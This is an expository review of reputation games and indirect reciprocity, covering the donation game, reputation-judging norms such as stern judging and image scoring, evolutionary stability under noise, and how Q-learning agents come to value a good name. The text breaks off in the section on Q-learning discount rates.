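# Conditional and unconditional cooperation among learning agents in reputation games

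## The game, the reputations and the strategies

A reputation game is a mathematical model of how strangers decide whether to help one another. Two agents meet, and one of them decides whether to give up something so that the other gains more. An observer then marks the first agent as good or bad, and later partners see the mark before they decide how to treat that agent. Biologists and economists use such models to study why people help others whom they will probably never meet again. Computer scientists use them to study software agents that learn from their own rewards, when those rewards alone give an agent no reason to help anyone. Ratings on online marketplaces work in a similar way. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) gives the example of Airbnb, which displays ratings for both hosts and guests.

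An agent in such a game can cooperate unconditionally, by helping everyone, or conditionally, by checking each partner's reputation and helping only those in good standing. As long as nobody misbehaves, an observer cannot tell the two strategies apart.

### A single meeting

The basic encounter is the donation game, in which a donor may pay a cost c to give a recipient a benefit b, where b is larger than c. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) uses b = 5 and c = 1 in its examples. With these values, a donor who helps gets −1 and the recipient gets 5. If the donor refuses, both get 0.

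Helping creates 4 units of value, but none of it goes to the donor. In a single meeting, the donor therefore does better by refusing, whoever the recipient is and whatever anyone else does. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. If all agents refuse, they all earn nothing, whereas if they all helped, and each was donor as often as recipient, each would average 2 units per meeting.

In some studies both agents decide at once, so each is donor and recipient in the same round, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Two helpers get 4 each, two refusers get 0, and when only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the other gets 5. An agent therefore gets 1 more by refusing than by helping, whether the other agent helps (5 rather than 4) or refuses (0 rather than −1). *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) uses this two-sided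 version, while Smit and Santos use the one-sided game. The incentives are the same in both, but in the one-sided game a donor loses points as soon as it helps and can receive help only in a later meeting. Smit and Santos remark that this delay makes learning slightly less consistent.

### What a visible reputation changes

In direct reciprocity, the same two agents meet repeatedly, so the recipient can help the donor in return and the donor may benefit overall. Reputation games rule this out by making repeat meetings rare or irrelevant, so any return has to come from a third party. The biologist Richard Alexander called this indirect reciprocity, and the modern theory starts with Nowak and Sigmund's *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (1998).

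In Nowak and Sigmund's model, every player has a public image score that starts at 0, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player also has a fixed threshold and helps only recipients whose score reaches it. Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players with 125 random meetings per generation, so each player had two or three meetings in its lifetime. A helper gave up a tenth of what the recipient gained, and players left offspring in proportion to their earnings. In one run, every player surviving after 166 generations had a threshold of 0, and so helped anyone whose score was not negative.

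A donor who helps loses 1 now but improves its record, and a later donor who consults that record may give it 5. Helping therefore increases the donor's expected payoff if it raises the chance of one later gift by more than 0.2. Nowak and Sigmund derived a condition of the same form. Cooperation can be stable only if the probability of knowing another player's image exceeds c/b, which is 0.2 here.

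Helping to earn a good reputation is worthwhile only if later donors take reputations into account. If everybody ignores reputations, a good one brings no benefit, whether those agents help everyone or no one, so refusing is again the better choice. Unconditional helpers therefore give other agents no incentive to help.

### The judging rules

Most later models, including Nowak and Sigmund's own simplified version, replace the running score with two labels, good and bad. A social norm is then the rule that turns what a donor did, and to whom, into the donor's new label. With two actions and two possible recipient reputations there are four cases to judge, and two possible verdicts in each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 norms. *Second-order* is the usual term for norms of this kind, which can take account of the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's action. Four of them dominate the research:

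| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

In every row, helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. This is true of only these four of the sixteen norms, which differ from one another only in how a donor is judged after meeting a bad recipient. Under image scoring, the recipient's reputation makes no difference, so helping is still good and refusing is still bad. Under simple standing, the donor is judged good whether it helps or refuses. Under stern judging, it is judged good only if it refuses. Under shunning, it is judged bad whatever it does.

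The labels "good" and "bad" are for the reader's convenience. Anastassacos and colleagues code them as 1 and 0 with no preset meaning, so the agents have to learn from experience what each one means.

### Who holds the verdict, and what goes wrong

Reputations are public when all agents share one verdict on each agent, which could happen through efficient gossip or a central judge who broadcasts its findings. They are private when each observer keeps its own verdicts. Two observers can then disagree about the same agent because they watched different meetings or one of them made a mistake. Nowak and Sigmund already tried a version of private reputations, in which about ten random onlookers saw each meeting and nobody else changed their opinion of the donor.

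The models include two kinds of mistake. An execution error, with probability e, makes an intended donation fail. An assessment error, with probability δ, makes an observer record the opposite of the verdict that the norm prescribes. Smit and Santos, like Radzvilavicius and colleagues, assume that an agent who means to refuse never helps by accident. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023), execution errors go both ways, so donors who mean to refuse sometimes help.

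Even small error rates give some well-meaning agents bad reputations. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* gives the probability that an agent who means to help a good recipient ends up in good standing as (1 − e)(1 − δ) + eδ. The first term is the probability that the donation succeeds and the observer records it correctly, and the second is the probability that the donation fails and the observer mistakes it for help. With both error rates at 2 per cent, as in the examples of Radzvilavicius and colleagues, the total is 0.9608, so about four well-meant acts in a hundred leave the donor with a bad reputation.

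### Three strategies, and where two of them part

A donor who sees only whether the recipient is in good or bad standing has four possible rules. The unconditional cooperator (ALLC) helps everyone and the unconditional defector (ALLD) helps no one. The discriminator (DISC), the basic conditional cooperator, helps recipients in good standing and refuses the rest. The fourth rule, which many models leave out, is to help only those in bad standing. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, call it the antidiscriminator and argue for including such unpromising options as a check on a model's results. "Conditional cooperator" has a different meaning in public-goods experiments, such as those of Fischbacher, Gaechter and Fehr in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, where it refers to someone who contributes more to a common pot the more the others contribute.

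When every agent is in good standing, discriminators and unconditional cooperators both help everyone they meet. They get the same payoffs and keep the same reputation, so an observer cannot tell them apart. They act differently only when the recipient is in bad standing, so if 4% of agents have a bad reputation, the two strategies differ in about 4% of meetings.

In those few meetings the discriminator refuses to help, so its payoff is 1 higher than the unconditional cooperator's. The effect on their reputations depends on the norm. Under stern judging, the discriminator gets a good reputation and the unconditional cooperator gets a bad one. Under image scoring the reverse happens, and the discriminator loses its good reputation for refusing someone who had refused others. Simple standing gives both a good reputation, and shunning gives both a bad one. These rare meetings account for much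 of the difference in how well the norms sustain cooperation.

A high rate of helping is therefore weak evidence about why agents help or whether they will keep helping. When discriminators and unconditional cooperators earn the same, their proportions can drift. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, unconditional cooperators spread among discriminators by chance, and defectors then returned and exploited them.

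### Copying the successful, or learning from one's own rewards

So far, we have taken the agents' strategies as given. Researchers model how agents acquire them in two quite different ways.

In evolutionary game theory, agents change strategy by copying others. In the model used by Radzvilavicius and colleagues, a randomly chosen agent compares its average payoff with that of another random agent and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w × difference)), where the difference is the second agent's payoff minus the first's and w sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. The probability is one half if the two earn the same, and about 88 per cent if w = 1 and the second agent earns 2 units more. In a very large population, random fluctuations average out, and each strategy's share grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its payoff is above or below the average. A strategy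 is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, it earns more than any rare alternative. ALLD is always evolutionarily stable, since a lone helper among defectors loses payoff by helping and receives no help in return.

To copy others, agents have to see what they earn as well as what they do. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) considers this often unrealistic, and cites behavioural experiments in which imitation accounted for about 62 per cent of people's strategic choices. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that have brought it higher rewards, without needing to know how anyone else is doing. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mechanism which works under imitation may not work for reinforcement learners,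 so results about imitators cannot be assumed to apply to them.

The standard method in this field is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. The number is a running estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action there. After each step the agent revises the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

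- s is the situation the agent faced. In the study by Anastassacos and colleagues it is simply the partner's reputation.
- a is what the agent did: help or refuse.
- r is the reward it received.
- s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table among the actions a′ available there.
- γ, the discount factor, is the weight from 0 to 1 on the next step's reward relative to the present one.
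- α, the learning rate, is how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. At 0 it never moves, and at 1 the agent forgets everything earlier.

For example, let α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 in the two-sided game. An agent meets a good partner, both help, and the agent receives 4. Its estimate for helping a good partner was 2, and the best value in the next situation is also 2. The bracketed term is 4 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = 3.8, and adding a tenth of it raises the estimate to 2.38. With γ = 0, the agent would ignore the next situation, and the estimate would rise only to 2.2.

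The agent usually picks the action with the highest value, but with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks at random so that it keeps testing alternatives. Smit and Santos simplify the update for the one-sided game. They drop the look-ahead term, assign the cost to the donor's latest action, and assign any gift to the recipient's own latest action as a donor.

If a learner of this kind sees only its partner's reputation, its table has four entries, one each for helping and refusing a good partner and one each for helping and refusing a bad partner. The higher value in each pair determines its effective strategy, which is DISC when helping scores higher for good partners and refusing scores higher for bad ones. The entries for bad partners change only when the learner meets one, so in a population where nearly everyone is good, it gets the least practice at deciding whether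 to help a bad partner, the one decision that separates DISC from ALLC.

### Attractors and basins

Whether agents copy or learn, the mix of strategies in the population changes over time and often settles into a state called an attractor. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it.

*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) presents a version of a game from a story by Rousseau, in which a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever others do. Two who hunt stag together get 4 each, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. If a share p of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter who meets partners at random earns 4p on average, which beats 3 only when p is above three quarters. Stag hunting therefore spreads to everyone if 80 per cent hunt stag at the start, but dies out if only 70 per cent do. Both end states are attractors, but the basin of the worse one, where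 everyone hunts hare, covers three quarters of the range. A population that starts near that state returns to it, even though everyone would gain if they all switched to stag.

Skyrms shows that a prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt when players may meet again. In his example, each round has a 60 per cent chance of being followed by another. Two players who cooperate until betrayed earn 7.5 each, while a permanent defector who meets one of them earns 7, so conditional cooperation is a best reply to itself. Defection is also a best reply to itself, because two defectors earn 5 each and a conditional cooperator who meets a defector earns only 4. Anastassacos and colleagues make the same point about reputation. Universal refusal to cooperate remains an equilibrium even under an effective norm, and agents can get stuck there.

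The size of each stable state's basin can depend on how the agents adapt, so knowing which states are stable is not enough to predict which one the agents will reach. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions* (Golman and Page, 2009) compared agents who copy better performers with agents who work out their own best reply. With only two actions, the learning rule made no difference. With several cooperative actions, both rules had the same stable states, but copying led to cooperation from every starting point where individual learning did, and from many others. The individual learners calculated best replies from full knowledge of what everyone else was doing, which is far more information than a Q-learner has.

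## Which strategies survive under which norm

To test whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable, theorists assume everyone uses it, let reputations settle, add one agent who behaves differently (a mutant), and compare payoffs. When reputations are public and everyone shares one norm, the mutant can act differently but cannot change the norm observers use to judge it.

### Defectors against the other strategies

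A population of unconditional cooperators has no defence against a defector, because they help whoever they meet. The defector receives as many gifts as everyone else and never gives any. If b = 5 and c = 1, one intended donation in a hundred fails, and each agent has one turn as donor and one as recipient, an unconditional cooperator earns 0.99 × (5 − 1) = 3.96 and the defector earns 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. The choice of norm makes no difference, because nobody acts on the reputations it assigns.

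Universal defection is stable under every norm. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for larger groups whose members contribute to a common pool.

How much a lone discriminator loses among defectors depends on the norm. Under stern judging and simple standing, a defector earns a good mark whenever it refuses a bad recipient, so about half the defectors are in good standing. The discriminator helps that half and loses about 0.5 per turn as donor. Under image scoring and shunning, a defector gets a good mark only when an observer makes a mistake. If observers err 1 per cent of the time, the discriminator finds almost nobody to help and loses about 0.01 per turn as donor.

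Discriminators can displace defectors if enough of them arrive together. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the tipping point for populations that copy successful agents. It equals c/b divided by the increase in a donor's chance of a good mark from helping a good recipient instead of refusing. With b = 5, c = 1 and error rates of 1 per cent, that is 0.2/0.9702, or 20.6 per cent. Discriminators earn more than defectors above this share and less below it.

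The tipping point is the same under all four norms. The norms differ only in the reputation they assign to donors who meet bad recipients. Discriminators and defectors both refuse to help bad recipients, so this difference affects both strategies alike.

### A worked example

Now suppose everyone is a discriminator, again with b = 5, c = 1 and both error rates at 1 per cent. We first need to find h, the long-run share of agents in good standing.

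A discriminator who meets a good recipient tries to help. It gets a good mark with probability 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802. A discriminator who meets a bad recipient refuses, which under stern judging earns a good mark unless the observer errs, so the probability is 0.99. The share of good agents stops changing when

h = 0.9802h + 0.99(1 − h)

which gives h = 0.99/1.0098, or about 0.980. In games between pairs, as Wei and colleagues note, a population always converges to a single level of this kind, however many agents start out with a bad name.

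Each discriminator therefore receives help with probability 0.99 × 0.980 = 0.971 and gives it just as often. Its payoff is 0.971 × (5 − 1) = 3.88.

A rare unconditional cooperator meets the same mix of recipients. With good ones it does as well as a discriminator. With bad ones it tries to help, and under stern judging it gets a good mark only if the donation succeeds and the observer errs, or if the donation fails and the observer records the refusal correctly. Those two chances add up to 0.0198. Its own long-run chance of being in good standing is

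0.9802 × 0.980 + 0.0198 × 0.020 = 0.961

so it earns 5 × 0.99 × 0.961 as a recipient, pays 0.99 as a donor and ends with 3.77. A rare defector is in good standing only 0.01 × 0.980 + 0.99 × 0.020 = 2.9 per cent of the time. It pays nothing and earns 5 × 0.99 × 0.029 = 0.14.

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, use this procedure to check their formulas numerically. Their donors may also look at their own standing, which leaves 15 alternative strategies to test against each resident. Repeating the three-strategy calculation for the other norms gives these results:

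| Norm | Discriminators in good standing | DISC (resident) earns | Rare ALLC earns | Rare ALLD earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 98% | 3.88 | 3.77 | 0.14 |
| Simple standing | 98% | 3.88 | 3.86 | 0.14 |
| Shunning | 34% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Image scoring | 34% | 1.33 | 3.86 | 0.05 |

Defectors do badly against discriminators under every norm. Unconditional cooperators earn clearly less than the residents under stern judging, only slightly less under simple standing, and almost three times as much under image scoring.

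Under shunning, discriminators keep out both rival strategies, but only a third of meetings end in help. A discriminator who meets a recipient with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation whatever it does, so bad reputations accumulate. A norm can therefore make a strategy stable without producing much cooperation. Radzvilavicius and colleagues describe a broad consensus that ranks stern judging first and simple standing close behind, with shunning and image scoring generally unable to support cooperation rates above 50 per cent.

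### The image-scoring problem

Under image scoring a discriminator ruins its own name by doing what makes it a discriminator. It refuses a bad recipient, observers mark it bad for refusing, the next discriminator refuses it in turn, and that agent gets a bad mark as well. A single mistake can travel through the population this way. The equation for h becomes

h = 0.9802h + 0.01(1 − h)

and its solution is 0.336. Better observers and more reliable donors would not help much. If both error rates shrink towards zero together, h settles near one third, because mistakes become rarer and so do the lucky errors that restore a good name.

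An unconditional cooperator never refuses anyone on purpose and keeps its good reputation 98 per cent of the time, so it spreads. Jiang and colleagues find that it does not take over completely but settles into a mixture with discriminators. With the numbers used here, discriminators make up 20.6 per cent of the mixture, which is also the tipping point against defectors. At that share, an act of help lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and brings back, on average, exactly 1 in later gifts. Defectors therefore do as well as the other two strategies, so selection does not remove them and they can accumulate by chance.

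Robert Sugden proposed a remedy in 1986, before image scoring was named. Under his standing rule, an agent that refuses to help loses its good standing only if the recipient deserved help. Panchanathan and Boyd argued in *A Tale of Two Defectors* (2003) that standing is important in the evolution of indirect reciprocity, and Smit and Santos cite that paper for the simple-standing norm. Image scoring and simple standing differ only in how they rate refusing to help a bad recipient. In the worked example, changing that rating from bad to good raises the share of discriminators in good standing from 34 to 98 per cent and their payoff from 1.33 to 3.88.

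### Drift from discriminators to unconditional cooperators

Simple standing has its own weakness, which is that it gives discriminators little advantage over unconditional cooperators. Both have equally good reputations, so the discriminator gains only the cost it saves by not helping bad recipients. Bad agents make up 2 per cent of the population, so this advantage is about 0.02. Under stern judging, an unconditional cooperator also loses its good reputation when it helps a bad recipient, and then probably misses a gift of 5. This raises the discriminator's advantage almost sixfold, to 0.11.

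Both advantages are proportional to the share of agents in bad standing, which comes entirely from errors. If both error rates fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the advantage shrinks to 0.002 under simple standing and 0.012 under stern judging. With no errors, both advantages are zero, and nothing stops unconditional cooperators from multiplying by chance. Once discriminators fall below about a fifth of the population, defectors earn more than either of the other strategies and spread.

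Nowak and Sigmund saw this sequence in their early simulations. In *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016) calculated how much it matters in small populations, where chance is strongest. In their model, one agent adopts a new strategy, and copying continues until that strategy has taken over or died out. A strategy with no advantage or disadvantage takes over a population of 50 with probability 1/50, so selection must favour any strategy that takes over more often than that. They set b = 5 and c = 1, let 8 per cent of intended donations fail, and included the antidiscriminator, which helps only those in bad standing.

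Under stern judging, simple standing and shunning, no mutant had an advantage over discriminators. A population under simple standing still spent part of its time in universal defection, because it could drift by chance from discrimination to unconditional cooperation, where selection strongly favoured defection. Under image scoring, no strategy could resist every mutant, but defection was the most common state. Stern judging produced the most cooperation at every population size.

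Populations under stern judging spent about half their time as discriminators and half as antidiscriminators, and they cooperated in both states. Stern judging is symmetrical, so antidiscriminators behave just as discriminators would if "good" and "bad" swapped meanings. An antidiscriminating population therefore cooperates while all its members are labeled "bad". Under simple standing, by contrast, populations also often became antidiscriminators before turning to defection.

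Santos and colleagues also found that under simple standing, more failed donations and more wrong verdicts raised cooperation. These errors produced agents with bad reputations, whom discriminators refused to help and unconditional cooperators gave up payoff to help. Cooperation under simple standing also rose with population size. In larger populations, the move from unconditional cooperation back to discrimination became stronger and the move to defection relatively weaker, until simple standing did about as well as stern judging. When failed donations were rare, this trend reversed, and in large populations with few errors, stern judging was the only norm that promoted cooperation.

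The cycle also appears when agents interact only with neighbours. *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017) placed 400 agents on a ring, with error rates of 1 per cent, and let each agent play with and copy only its neighbours. When every agent had just two neighbours, unconditional cooperators replaced clusters of discriminators, defectors replaced the cooperators, and discriminators then replaced the defectors, under all four norms.

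On better-connected rings, image scoring could still produce the full cycle. Under simple standing, unconditional cooperators sometimes replaced clusters of discriminators, but defectors did not, so the first step of the drift need not lead to the second. When verdicts were public and b was large enough, populations using either stern judging or simple standing reached nearly full cooperation, but stern judging mostly failed when verdicts were private.

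Researchers can miss this weakness if they test norms only against defectors. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* considers only defectors because they are the most immediate threat, but acknowledges that more benevolent invaders may be indistinguishable from the residents and persist alongside them.

### The leading eight

Simple standing and stern judging belong to a larger family of norms. In *How Should We Define Goodness?* (2004), Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that keep cooperation stable. Observers could judge a donor by its previous standing, its action and the recipient's standing, which gives eight cases and 2⁸ = 256 possible norms. Donors could consult their own standing and the recipient's, which gives 16 strategies. Only eight of the 4,096 pairs of norm and strategy were both evolutionarily stable and highly cooperative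 in the donation game, as Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) recount in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*. Ohtsuki and Iwasa named these pairs in the title of a later paper, *The Leading Eight* (2006).

All eight norms agree on five of the eight verdicts:

| Donor's own standing | Recipient's standing | Verdict if the donor helps | Verdict if the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
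| Good | Good | good | bad |
| Good | Bad | varies | good |
| Bad | Good | good | bad |
| Bad | Bad | varies | varies |

Each of the three varying entries can be good or bad, which gives eight norms. Glynatsi and colleagues express the shared entries as four principles. Good agents help each other and keep their good reputations. Anyone who refuses to help a good recipient gets a bad reputation. A good agent may refuse to help a bad recipient without harming its reputation. A bad agent can regain a good reputation by helping a good recipient.

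Image scoring and shunning both violate the third principle, because a good agent who refuses to help a bad recipient loses its good reputation. Simple standing and stern judging satisfy all four principles, and they are the only members of the eight that ignore the donor's own reputation. Two of the others, standing and consistent standing, are paired with a slightly different strategy, in which a donor with a bad reputation helps even a bad recipient.

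The fourth principle is less essential than the rest. Glynatsi and colleagues also describe the "secondary sixteen", norms under which a bad agent refuses to help a good recipient and regains its good name anyway. These norms can also sustain full cooperation, but only if b is more than twice c. A bad agent loses b but saves c by not helping, so a good name is worth b − c instead of b, and helping is worthwhile only if b − c exceeds c.

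Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, looked for the norm that would win if norms competed. They simulated 64 tribes of 64 agents. Each tribe had its own norm, initially drawn at random from the 256 possible norms. Within a tribe, agents copied strategies that earned well. Tribes sometimes came into conflict, richer tribes tended to win, and the loser's norm moved towards the winner's, one verdict at a time. After 9,000 generations they recorded which verdicts had become nearly universal, and they repeated the simulation 500 times for each value of b. Stern judging emerged for every form of conflict they tried.

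Pacheco and colleagues attribute stern judging's success to its clarity. In every type of encounter, one action is good and the other is bad, and a single good action restores a good reputation. The result depends on competition between groups, and they acknowledge that passing on norms one verdict at a time is artificial. They also tested the leading norms separately with all 16 strategies present. Stern judging again did best over a wide range of benefits, standing and simple standing performed similarly, and image scoring did much worse.

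The principles carry over to groups with one adjustment. In three-player games where each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool, Wei and colleagues found 128 norms that stayed stable and highly cooperative even when contributions brought little extra return. Under all of them, agents contribute when both partners are good, and a good agent withholds its contribution if exactly one partner is bad. With two players, the rule reduces to the leading eight. In groups, though, 12 of the 128 norms have a second equilibrium in which nearly everyone is bad, so a population with too many bad reputations may never recover.

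### Exact conditions under noise

Most of the early analysis assumed that errors were vanishingly rare. Glynatsi and colleagues removed that assumption by calculating what a good reputation is worth. They compare the total future payoff of an agent who is good now with that of one who is bad now, and write the difference as Δv. A strategy is stable exactly when, in every situation it can face, the act it prescribes is the better one once reputation is counted:

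- where the strategy says help, (gain in the chance of a good mark from helping) × Δv must be greater than c;
- where it says refuse, that product must be less than c.

If everyone defects, Δv is zero, so the product is zero in every situation. This is less than c, and ALLD therefore passes the test under any norm.

If everyone discriminates and the norm ignores the donor's own standing, Δv equals b. An agent keeps its current label until its next turn as donor, and on average it has one turn as recipient before then, so a good label brings it an average of one extra gift.

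These two inequalities explain the worked example. Under all four norms, helping a good recipient raises the chance of a good mark by 0.97, and 0.97 × 5 is well above 1, so helping is worthwhile. For discrimination to survive, helping a bad recipient must not be worthwhile. Under simple standing and shunning, it does not affect the donor's reputation, and under stern judging it lowers the chance of a good mark by 0.97, so discriminators are right to refuse. Under image scoring, it raises the chance by 0.97, as much as helping a good recipient does, so no value of b can make it worthwhile both to help the good and to refuse the bad.

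For simple standing and stern judging the condition for stability is

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2δ)(1 − e)(1 − p)]

where p is the chance that an observer mistakes a refusal for help. With both familiar errors at 1 per cent and p at zero, a ratio of 1.03 is enough. At a ratio of 5, if observers' wrong verdicts are the only errors, discriminators remain stable until δ reaches 40 per cent.

Stern judging and simple standing have the same threshold, which is surprising because stern judging often wins in simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that it has an advantage because mutants lose more under it. In their comparison over all 15 possible deviations, mutants fell further behind the residents under stern judging than under simple standing. In the worked example, the unconditional cooperator also loses more under stern judging (0.11) than under simple standing (0.02).

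Staying, not stern judging, is the norm that tolerates the most noise. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposed it as a simple alternative. Under Staying, observers leave the donor's reputation unchanged when the recipient is bad. A bad reputation therefore lasts longer, which makes a good one worth slightly more than b and gives agents a stronger reason to protect it.

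Observers who judge partly at random can also make every strategy earn the same among discriminators. This happens if they always approve of help and forgive a refusal with a fixed probability, about 80 per cent for b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 1 per cent, so that the expected return from helping exactly equals its cost. No mutant gains by entering such a population, but selection does not remove mutants either.

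All these conditions concern one rare mutant in an otherwise uniform population. They show that discriminators under simple standing have an advantage, however small, over unconditional cooperators. They don't cover populations where several strategies are already common, which Glynatsi and colleagues identify as a subject for future work.

### Matching judgment to conduct

Peña and colleagues propose consistency as a single explanation for why some norms do better than others. They call a norm consistent if observers give a good mark to exactly those who act as the population's strategy prescribes. Discriminators refuse to help bad recipients. Under stern judging, observers approve of that refusal and disapprove of help, so the norm is consistent with the strategy. Under simple standing, observers approve of both, so unconditional cooperators get a good mark for helping bad recipients, which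 discriminators would never do.

To test the idea, Peña and colleagues let observers take account of both players' actions and both players' reputations. That gives 65,536 norms and, with 16 strategies, 1,048,576 combinations of norm and strategy. They evaluated every combination in the prisoner's dilemma (which includes the donation game), the stag hunt, and the snowdrift game, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. With both error rates at 2 per cent, they measured how often residents cooperated and the share of possible payoffs for which residents resisted every mutant.

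A distinct group of 1,024 combinations was both highly cooperative and highly stable. Each pairs a consistent norm with a strategy in which agents in good standing help good agents and refuse to help bad ones. Of the leading eight, only stern judging and consistent standing belong to this group.

In stag hunts, unconditional cooperators invade under the inconsistent norms, the four of the leading eight, including simple standing, that assign a good reputation for helping a bad recipient. A resident in bad standing still cooperates with a good partner, and the best reply to cooperation in a stag hunt is to cooperate. A discriminator that refuses to cooperate with such a resident therefore gets a lower payoff than an unconditional cooperator, and its reputation is no better.

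Under stern judging, two discriminators in bad standing refuse to cooperate with each other. In some snowdrift games, a mutant that cooperates whenever its own reputation is bad can earn more than they do in such encounters, because even one-sided cooperation yields a high payoff. Peña and colleagues call this mutant a contrite discriminator. Contrite discriminators with a consistent norm resist every mutant in all three kinds of game, provided that intended cooperation never fails and wrong judgments of reputation are extremely rare. Consistent standing is the only one of the leading eight norms with this property.

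The ranking changes little for the donation game alone. Peña and colleagues confirm that all leading eight norms are stable in every prisoner's dilemma they consider, and simple standing scores poorly only because their index gives equal weight to stag hunts and snowdrift games. Their result matters most for agents who must use one norm across several kinds of interaction. It also gives a reason for the thin margin in the worked example, where observers under simple standing give unconditional cooperators and discriminators good marks equally often.

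### Stable mixtures and scarce resources

Some models depart from this pattern because they change the strategies or the game. *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence in N-player giving games* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2025) studies agents who combine reputation with "paying it forward". Such an agent helps anyone if it received help in the previous round, and otherwise helps only those in good standing. If b is more than twice c, these reciprocators settle into a stable mixture with unconditional defectors.

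The mixture persists because each type does well when it is rare. When reciprocators are common, most of them have just received help, so they give freely, which benefits defectors. When reciprocators are scarce, few have received help, so they give only to one another. In games between two players, the reciprocators' share is (b − 2c)/(b − c), which is 75 per cent for b = 5 and c = 1. Their share falls to 50 per cent in groups of three and to about 14 per cent in groups of ten.

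Contrary to the usual results, a few reciprocators can invade a population of defectors here, and unconditional cooperators cannot enter the mixture. Both findings depend on the strong assumption that every reciprocator has a permanently good name and everyone else, including the unconditional cooperator, a permanently bad one. Reciprocators can then always recognise each other, and a lone reciprocator among defectors helps nobody and so loses nothing. Even a small cost for keeping track of past help and reputations makes universal defection stable again, although the mixture also survives if the cost is low enough.

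Jiang and colleagues instead change the payoffs according to how scarce (n = 0) or abundant (n = 1) resources are. A donor who helps loses n × c, and one who refuses loses (1 − n) × c. At n = 1 this is the ordinary donation game. Below n = 1/2, a donor loses more by refusing than by helping, as might happen in a fishery so depleted that restraint is a matter of survival. If n stays fixed at such a low level, unconditional cooperation is stable under all four norms and universal defection under none. Under stern judging, discriminators are stable as well, and which of the two strategies prevails depends on the starting mix. This exception is limited because helping is no longer a sacrifice when resources are that scarce.

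It also disappears when the agents' behaviour affects the resource. In Jiang and colleagues' model, cooperation restores resources and defection depletes them. Widespread defection makes resources scarce, which allows discriminators to invade. Their cooperation then makes resources abundant again, and under those conditions they outperform unconditional cooperators. With b = 3, and with resources recovering whenever more than a quarter of donors help, every starting point under stern judging led to a population of only discriminators. Under image scoring, some populations still ended in universal defection.

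## How a learning agent comes to value a good reputation

A test for evolutionary stability compares the average payoffs of whole strategies, which a reinforcement learner does not have. After each decision, the learner receives a reward and adjusts one number in its table, so it will learn to help strangers only if that number comes to reflect the benefit of helping.

### One decision and its delayed reward

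Suppose that b = 5 and c = 1, that both agents in a meeting act at the same time, and that everyone except our learner is a discriminator. The learner meets a partner, and both are in good standing.

1. The learner helps or refuses. Its partner helps in either case, because the partner sees only the learner's present label. The learner gets 4 if it helps and 5 if it refuses.
2. An observer relabels the learner as good if it helped and bad if it refused.
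3. The learner meets a different agent, who reads the new label and gives it 5 or nothing.

An agent that refuses gets 1 more in the first meeting and 5 less in the second. But Q-learning credits each reward to the action the agent has just taken, so the gift in the second meeting raises the entry for whatever the agent does in that meeting, by the same amount whether it helps or refuses. Nothing in the reward itself connects the gift to the earlier act that earned it. This is the problem of delayed credit, and reputation makes it worse than usual because the gift comes from someone who was not present at the first meeting.

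In the Q-learning formula, only the look-ahead term γ max Q(s′, a′) can credit an act of help with the gifts that a good label brings later. If the table already holds higher values for situations in which the learner is good than for those in which it is bad, γ times the difference enters the estimate for the earlier decision about whether to help. The learner must therefore learn that a good label brings more gifts before it can learn that helping is worthwhile because it leads to a good label. Until then, the learner estimates each act of help as a loss of 1.

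Smit and Santos use a simplified update that avoids the problem through bookkeeping, which works because the experimenter already knows which act led to each gift.

### When a good name is worth its cost

Geng and colleagues worked out how heavily a standard Q-learner must weight future rewards for the look-ahead term to exceed the cost of helping. Each agent sees its own label and sees its partner's with probability q. If it doesn't see its partner's label, it treats the partner as good. The norm is image scoring. Agents can choose what to do only with partners they take to be good and must always refuse the others, a restriction that matters a great deal later on.

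In a population where everyone discriminates and is in good standing, a learner that always helps gets b − c in every meeting. With later rewards discounted by γ, this adds up to (b − c)/(1 − γ), which is 40 when b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9.

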